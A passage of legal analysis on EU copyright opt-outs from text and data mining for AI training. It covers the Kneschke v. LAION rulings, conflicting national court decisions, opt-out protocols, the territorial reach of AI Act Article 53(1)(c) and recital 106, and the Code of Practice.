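The Hamburg Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025 (case 5 U 104/24). It confirmed that the research exception covered LAION. It also decided the question the lower court had left open, holding that the general exception applied as well because the agency's reservation was not machine-readable.

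Under the court's test, software must be able to capture the text and interpret it, so that an automated process leaves the reserved content alone. CMS notes that the agency's clause met the first requirement, since it appeared in both the terms and the website's source code. It failed the second. Hogan Lovells, in *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*, adds that the clause did not mention text and data mining, so a machine would have had to infer from the wording that the ban covered it.

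The Higher Regional Court reached the result Hugenholtz wanted, but its reasoning only partly supports him. Like the lower court, it judged machine readability by the technology available at the time of use, the second half of 2021. It stressed that generative systems able to understand such a text reached the public only at the end of 2022. It found that Kneschke had failed to prove that suitable technology existed in 2021, not that such technology was impossible then. Hugenholtz was writing in 2025 and based his argument on what crawlers could do at that time.

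Paul Keller makes the same point in *LAION Round 2* (2025), written for the digital policy think tank Open Future. He doubts that a court would reach the same conclusion about identical terms in a dispute from 2025. He reads the judgment as requiring a reservation to be "machine-actionable", meaning that software can act on it, but as giving little guidance on which forms now qualify. Developers may therefore be able to rely on the ruling for data they collected in 2021, but much less for data they collect today.

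Under its rules on evidence, CMS reports, the miner has to prove that no valid reservation existed, but the right holder must first explain what the reservation was and, where necessary, why a machine could read it. Miners should therefore keep dated records of each site's robots.txt file and terms. A right holder who relies on a reservation written in prose should collect evidence of what language software could do at the time.

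The court also considered the opt-out in its three-step test, counting it in LAION's favour that a valid reservation could have prevented the copying. The form a reservation must take therefore affects how easily the exception can be justified. If only technically skilled website owners can opt out, the court's argument is much weaker for all other authors.

### Other courts and the Federal Court of Justice

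In *DPG Media v. HowardsHome*, the Amsterdam District Court had already come closer to Hugenholtz's position. The case concerned a news aggregation service that automatically reused publishers' RSS feeds, which list new articles in a standard format that software can read. According to Mondaq's *AI and the Redefinition of Law in Code*, the court treated recital 18 as binding in its judgment of 30 October 2024, so a reservation for online content had to use metadata, tags or other technical means. Otherwise, the exception remained available. Keller adds that the court required a reservation that automated systems could detect and process in practice, but did not prescribe one standard.

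The Amsterdam court may have reached a sensible result, but a recital cannot bind by itself, and if it did, its words about terms and conditions would bind too. In October 2025, the Danish Maritime and Commercial Court took nearly the opposite view. Keller reports that it held that a ban on scraping or data mining in a publicly accessible web policy could be an appropriate reservation. Neither case concerned AI training, but both courts applied the same article. A developer that crawls the whole web could therefore find that the same written opt-out is invalid in Amsterdam and valid in Copenhagen.

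Kneschke took his case to the German Federal Court of Justice (I ZR 281/25). *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translated court press release republished by CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, gave the hearing date as 3 September 2026. Deutschlandfunk's *Fotograf klagt am Bundesgerichtshof gegen KI-Training* (2026) reported that morning that the judges would hear the case that day. Six days later, Preiss's *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (2026) described the court as about to refer the dispute to the Court of Justice of the European Union, with questions about mining, machine-readable opt-outs and the research exception.

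Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the decision. If the German judges refer the case, the decision will be a list of questions, and the final judgment will come later. They could also rule for LAION on the research exception alone, and then they wouldn't need to decide whether the agency's terms were machine-readable. A reference on the form an opt-out must take would be more useful to commercial developers and right holders, because neither the Hamburg courts nor the Federal Court can settle the conflict between Amsterdam and Copenhagen.

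### Opting out by site or by file

Even if robots.txt is a valid form, it works only for people who control a website. Kneschke could not edit the agency's file, and a songwriter cannot edit the files of the many sites that publish lyrics. When someone copies a picture to another site, the original site's robots.txt does not cover the copy. A site-level opt-out therefore suits newspapers and scientific publishers far better than individual authors.

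Robots.txt also gives site owners only limited control. They can use it to give instructions to all crawlers or to particular ones by name, but it was not designed to control what happens to a page once a crawler has copied it. An owner who wants a site to appear in search results but not in training data depends on companies using separately named crawlers for the two purposes. The owner must also know those names, and may learn of a new crawler only after it has visited.

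Metadata inside a file solves part of this problem, because it can stay with a photograph when it is copied from one site to another. But many platforms remove metadata when users upload pictures, and screenshots don't preserve it. Plain text has no obvious place for it. A miner usually has to download a file before it can read the reservation inside. The author can also do little about unmarked copies already online.

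Some right holders try to reserve their rights in a whole catalogue at once. The claimant in the Munich music case put its reservation in the imprint of its own website, the page on which German sites identify their operator. With this approach, the claimant does not have to mark every copy of every song, but nothing directs a crawler to that page if it finds the lyrics elsewhere.

Several groups are working on clearer signals. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, set up a group to agree on terms for AI-related preferences and ways to express them through robots.txt. Keller, who co-edits the group's vocabulary, reported in December 2025 that the work had largely stalled. The draft defined only "Foundation Model Production" and "Search", and participants were not close to agreeing on either.

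Meanwhile, others developed their own systems. In September 2025 Cloudflare launched an extension of robots.txt with separate signals for AI training, AI input and search. The RSL Collective, supported mainly by American online publishers and content delivery networks, followed in December with a protocol that directs crawlers to a licence file, which can also state payment terms. The TDM Reservation Protocol and TDM·AI focus on Article 4(3), while broader schemes for labelling media files include their own opt-outs. Each system helps right holders express what they want, but small developers find it harder to comply with them all as the number of systems grows.

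Keller proposes a shared vocabulary, so that a reservation means the same thing in every protocol. LAION had argued on appeal that software must be able to locate, understand and correctly classify a restriction without risk of misinterpretation. That standard is too demanding, since even robots.txt files contain mistakes, but a shared vocabulary would reduce the uncertainty for both sides. It would also help with ordinary website terms, because a language model can interpret a clause more reliably when the words in it have a settled meaning.

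The European Commission consulted on such protocols under the AI Act and the Code until January 2026 so that it could draw up a list of generally agreed ones. Developers can use such a list to see which signals they must at least respect, and right holders can use it to decide where to focus their effort. The list cannot invalidate other forms of opt-out, because the Commission has no power to narrow Article 4(3) in this way. If the Court of Justice accepts opt-outs in ordinary language, a developer that follows only the listed protocols will still be at risk.

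Keller also fears that without open standards, new intermediaries will use opt-outs to charge crawlers for access to the open web. This would be a more concentrated version of the licensing market that Hugenholtz predicted in 2019, with commercial miners depending on these technical intermediaries as well as on content owners.

In February 2026, a European Parliament report proposed an official register of opt-outs, which could help authors who don't control the websites or files that contain their works. A developer could look up a work in the register regardless of where it found a copy, but it would first have to recognise the work. That is fairly easy for a recording with an identification code but much harder for a cropped photograph without a caption.

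## Whether the opt-out binds models trained outside the EU

Copyright is territorial, so each country's law governs the copying that takes place there. Companies train most of the popular AI models in the United States or elsewhere outside the EU. Poesen (2025), in *Which Country's Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI*, and Hugenholtz, in his 2026 article, both start from the law of the country where the training took place, as the EU's Rome II Regulation on non-contractual claims prescribes. A developer that copies a Dutch newspaper onto servers in California therefore needs a defence under American law, such as fair use, not Article 4 with its opt-out.

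The AI Act, by contrast, regulates any model that a company makes available to users in the EU, as Quintais (2025) explains in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*. Article 53(1)(c) obliges providers of general-purpose models to "put in place a policy to comply with Union law on copyright", and in particular to identify and respect opt-outs. According to recital 106, this duty applies "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying for training took place, because no provider should gain an advantage on the EU market from lower copyright standards abroad. Hugenholtz calls the recital "curious" (*merkwaardig*). If it means what it appears to mean, a company that trains a general-purpose model in California and offers it in the EU needs a policy to respect opt-outs, including those of Dutch publishers.

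### A policy rather than perfect compliance

Strictly speaking, Hugenholtz writes, Article 53(1)(c) obliges providers only to draw up a policy for complying with EU copyright law, not to comply with it. They probably also have to carry out the policy in good faith. But they do not have to follow copyright law "in all its peculiarities" (translated from the Dutch), since no company document could settle every vague or contradictory detail. He adds that full compliance with EU copyright law is essentially impossible, because that law consists of directives that become enforceable only through national laws, which differ.

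"Impossible" is too strong. Danish and Dutch courts disagree about opt-outs in website terms, for example, but a provider can satisfy both by respecting every opt-out that either would accept. The distinction is sound, though, and it matters in practice. If a software fault makes a crawler miss one newspaper's opt-out, the company may have infringed copyright without breaching the AI Act. But a company that has a good policy and instructs its crawlers to ignore it has breached the Act even on Hugenholtz's modest reading.

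The duty belongs to administrative law, and breaching it is not in itself copyright infringement. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, investigates providers of general-purpose models, and the Commission can order measures or impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. The duty covers only model providers. Quintais (2025) points out in *Generative AI, copyright and the AI Act* that an organisation that only compiles datasets, such as LAION, falls outside it.

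### Whether right holders can sue

German scholars disagree about whether a right holder can sue over a breach of the duty. According to Hugenholtz, some argue that the AI Act does not exclude private claims, while Peukert and Antoine conclude from its structure that it does. Unlike the EU's data protection regulation, the Act contains no rules on private enforcement, apart from a right to complain in Article 89(2). That right belongs to companies that build products on someone else's model, so right holders such as newspapers cannot use it. Recital 170 states that existing law already offers effective remedies to people whose rights AI systems harm, which suggests to Hugenholtz that the legislature did not want to add new ones. He expects the Court of Justice will have to decide.

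The recital's reasoning works for training inside the EU, where a publisher can sue for copyright infringement, but not for training abroad, where the publisher has no such claim under EU law and would most want another one. However, a private claim for damages over copying in California would come very close to applying EU copyright law there, and the Act is supposed to leave copyright enforcement unchanged. Peukert and Antoine therefore seem to have the better argument, which leaves publishers dependent on the AI Office when models are trained abroad.

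### Three readings of recital 106

A Californian company that sells a model in the EU needs a copyright policy under any interpretation, because the AI Act applies to providers wherever they are established (Article 2). The dispute is about what the policy must cover, and Hugenholtz compares three answers.

Quintais and Peukert defend a territorial reading, on which the recital adds nothing to Article 53(1)(c) and the policy has to cover only acts that EU copyright law already governs. Hugenholtz defends this reading most fully. He argues that the Court of Justice attaches no meaning to a recital unless an operative provision expresses it, and that it is hard to see how a company could violate a copyright rule that does not apply to its conduct. The duty also centres on an opt-out that exists in this form only in the EU. Right holders elsewhere can hardly be expected to know about it or use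 it, and Chinese or Indian developers who train their models at home can hardly be expected to follow European rules that have no force there.

Hugenholtz adds that the duty would still have a purpose, since the AI Office could act against companies that flout copyright within the EU, and law-abiding companies would not have to fear competitors who ignore the rules. This is his weakest argument, because a company that trains in Amsterdam would have to respect opt-outs while a competitor that trains in California and sells to the same customers would not. The Amsterdam company could escape the disadvantage by moving its training abroad. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) describes recital 106 as intended to prevent such arbitrage, although it also reports Quintais's view that the recital creates more confusion than clarity.

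The argument from case law is stronger but not conclusive. *All AIs on the EU* (2025) notes that recitals can still help to interpret an unclear provision. Article 53(1)(c) does not mention where the copying takes place, so a court could rely on recital 106 to decide whether location matters.

Stieper and Denga, in a study for the EU, and Abbamonte, a senior Commission official, conclude the opposite. Abbamonte calls respect for EU copyright a "market-entry requirement", meaning that anyone who wants to sell a model in the EU must have a policy that applies EU copyright standards to its training, wherever the training takes place. Hugenholtz says that the recital's reference to a level playing field supports this reading, and that the reading seems to be gaining acceptance in the mostly German literature.

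EU product safety law inspired the AI Act, so it is natural to compare the opt-out with product rules. A toy from China must meet European safety standards before a shop in Rotterdam can sell it. But an inspector can test the toy, whereas ignoring an opt-out is part of how a company makes a model and may leave no trace in the product. The EU has banned the sale of some goods because of how they were made, for instance with forced labour, so it could set a similar condition for AI models. One would expect the legislature to state that condition in an article, though. Article 2, on which Stieper and Denga rely, determines which companies the Act binds but not what their policies must contain.

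Hugenholtz then proposes a pragmatic compromise: providers would have to respect opt-outs wherever they collect data and train, but the rest of EU copyright law would apply only where it already does. He argues that this is faithful to both the article and the recital without overburdening right holders and providers outside Europe. In both texts, the policy serves "in particular" to respect opt-outs, and he sees further support in the Code of Practice.

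### A Californian model and a Dutch news site

Suppose a company in California copies a Dutch news site's articles in spring 2026, although the site has validly opted out. The company trains a new model on them, also in California, and starts selling it in the EU that autumn. American law governs the publisher's copyright claim over the training, whichever reading of the AI Act is right.

If Quintais and Peukert are right, the company's policy does not have to cover the Californian crawl, and the opt-out has no effect on it. The company would still have to consider EU copyright law for copies it makes in Europe. It could make such copies if it ran its crawlers on rented servers in Ireland. It could also make them if the model had memorised some of the articles and ran on European servers, since the Munich court in the GEMA case treated memorised lyrics as copies.

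Under the market-entry requirement, the company's policy must provide for respecting the Dutch opt-out in California. If the company's crawlers routinely ignore opt-outs, the AI Office can investigate and the Commission can impose a fine. The publisher receives no compensation from that, but it gains some leverage in licence negotiations.

Hugenholtz's middle way leads to the same outcome for the news site. The outcome differs if the company has also downloaded a Dutch novel from a pirate library and the novelist has never opted out. Article 4 permits mining only with lawful access, so a policy based on the whole of EU copyright law would have to exclude the pirated copy, while a policy that only has to respect opt-outs would not have to. The narrower policy would therefore give a newspaper that opted out in its robots.txt file better protection against foreign training than a novelist whose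 book was pirated.

### The objection from China and India

Hugenholtz's remark about Chinese and Indian developers also counts against his own proposed middle way. These developers would have to obey the opt-out while training at home, even though he describes that rule as unique to Europe. His proposal reduces the number of European rules they must follow, but he does not explain why any should apply. Peukert's objection also remains, because an opt-out under Article 4(3) only limits an exception to EU copyright. A developer does not need that exception where EU copyright law does not govern the copying.

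He could answer that respecting opt-outs is easy, since crawlers anywhere can read robots.txt and a developer in Bangalore can obey it without studying European case law. He could add that no one has to sell models in the EU. The first argument holds as long as the opt-out is written in code, but the burden grows considerably if a clause in ordinary Dutch also counts. The second argument supports the market-entry requirement equally well, so it gives no reason to stop at opt-outs.

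Timing is a further difficulty, which Hugenholtz does not discuss. An Indian company might train a model for its home market and decide a year later to offer it in Europe. It could not undo the copying, so it would have to retrain the model without the reserved works or stay out of the EU. The exception would be if the AI Office accepted a policy for future training, which the word "policy" perhaps allows.

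The wording gives him little support either. "In particular" singles out the most important part of a duty that covers all of EU copyright law, but it does not give that part a wider geographical reach than the rest. The middle way is therefore a less convincing interpretation of the Act than either of its rivals, although it would make a reasonable amendment. Hugenholtz does not insist on it, and concludes that it is "not certain" (translated) whether companies that train outside the EU must follow the European rules in their policies.

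### The Code of Practice

In practice, much depends on what the companies have promised. The copyright chapter of the July 2025 Code of Practice, drafted under Peukert's chairmanship, contains five measures. Measure 1.1 requires signatories to have an internal policy document that assigns responsibilities, and encourages them to publish a summary. (Hugenholtz later describes this correctly, but at one point he writes that a "measure 2.2" makes the summary compulsory.) Measure 1.2 commits signatories not to circumvent technical protection or send crawlers to known pirate sites. Measure 1.3 concerns robots.txt and other opt-outs.

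Hugenholtz finds measure 1.4 the most remarkable. It commits signatories to safeguards against infringing output and requires them to forbid infringing use in their terms. He is right that this goes beyond Article 4, which covers copying for analysis, not what a model later produces. He adds that the measure even goes beyond EU copyright law where it concerns a provider's liability for infringements by others, which the EU has largely left to national law. This is true of a model built into another company's product, but less so of a provider's own chatbot, because the Munich court found OpenAI itself liable for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers.

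Measure 1.5 gives right holders a contact point and a complaints procedure. Providers must respond diligently and within a reasonable time, but the Code does not specify what they must do if a complaint is justified. Hugenholtz contrasts this with the notice-and-takedown arrangements that internet intermediaries have accepted.

These measures support Hugenholtz's middle way less than he suggests. He writes that the Code concentrates on making the opt-out work, but only one of the five measures is about opt-outs, and the rules on pirate sites and infringing output belong to wider copyright law. The Code is also voluntary, so it cannot show what the Act requires of companies that have not signed it.

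OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code. Hugenholtz lists Meta and xAI as non-signatories, though xAI accepted the separate chapter on safety and security. The Commission approved the Code on 1 August 2025, so signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to its preamble, however, following the Code does not amount to complying with copyright law. A Californian signatory's promise to obey robots.txt may help the Dutch publisher more than a favourable reading of recital 106, because the promise applies wherever the crawler runs.

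Hugenholtz doubts that the Code will calm the dispute, citing the fierce reaction to its third draft from organisations representing authors, performers and other right holders. His doubt is reasonable, since the Code does not provide for payment for training. Licensing may do more to calm the dispute. The European Copyright Society (2025) observed that, amid the legal uncertainty, AI training was in effect already moving towards licensing as the default.

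### The Advocate General on training abroad

*Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* gives the Court of Justice an opportunity to consider training outside the EU. In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Szpunar (2026) devotes a separate passage to whether EU copyright and related rights can protect against such training.

The passage belongs to the hypothetical part of the opinion, so the judges will not rule on it if they follow his advice on admissibility. It also concerns the reach of copyright itself rather than what a policy under the AI Act must contain, though the two are connected. On the territorial reading, the duty extends as far as EU copyright does, so a ruling that brought some foreign training under EU copyright would extend the duty to that training too. If the judges ruled instead that EU copyright stops at the border, an opt-out could bind a Californian developer only through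 the market-entry requirement or Hugenholtz's middle way.

Szpunar sees no territorial obstacle to applying the press publishers' right to Gemini's answers. A Dutch publisher may therefore have an easier case against the answers Gemini gives to European readers than against its training.

### Enforcement so far

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models placed on the EU market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's power to fine providers took effect on 2 August 2026. The model in the example is new, so its provider has no transitional period.

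The enforcement that has become public concerns safety. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, and that several organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers urged EU leaders to enforce the Act and the Code fully, with fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also want the EU to be able to check providers' declarations about themselves. Copyright policies are also hard to check, because they are internal documents and outsiders rarely see what a crawler has collected. Article 53(1)(d) of the Act helps a little by requiring providers to publish a summary of their training content. A publisher that finds its site there despite an opt-out can alert the AI Office, which would then have to decide whether the duty to respect opt-outs extends to a crawl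 in California.
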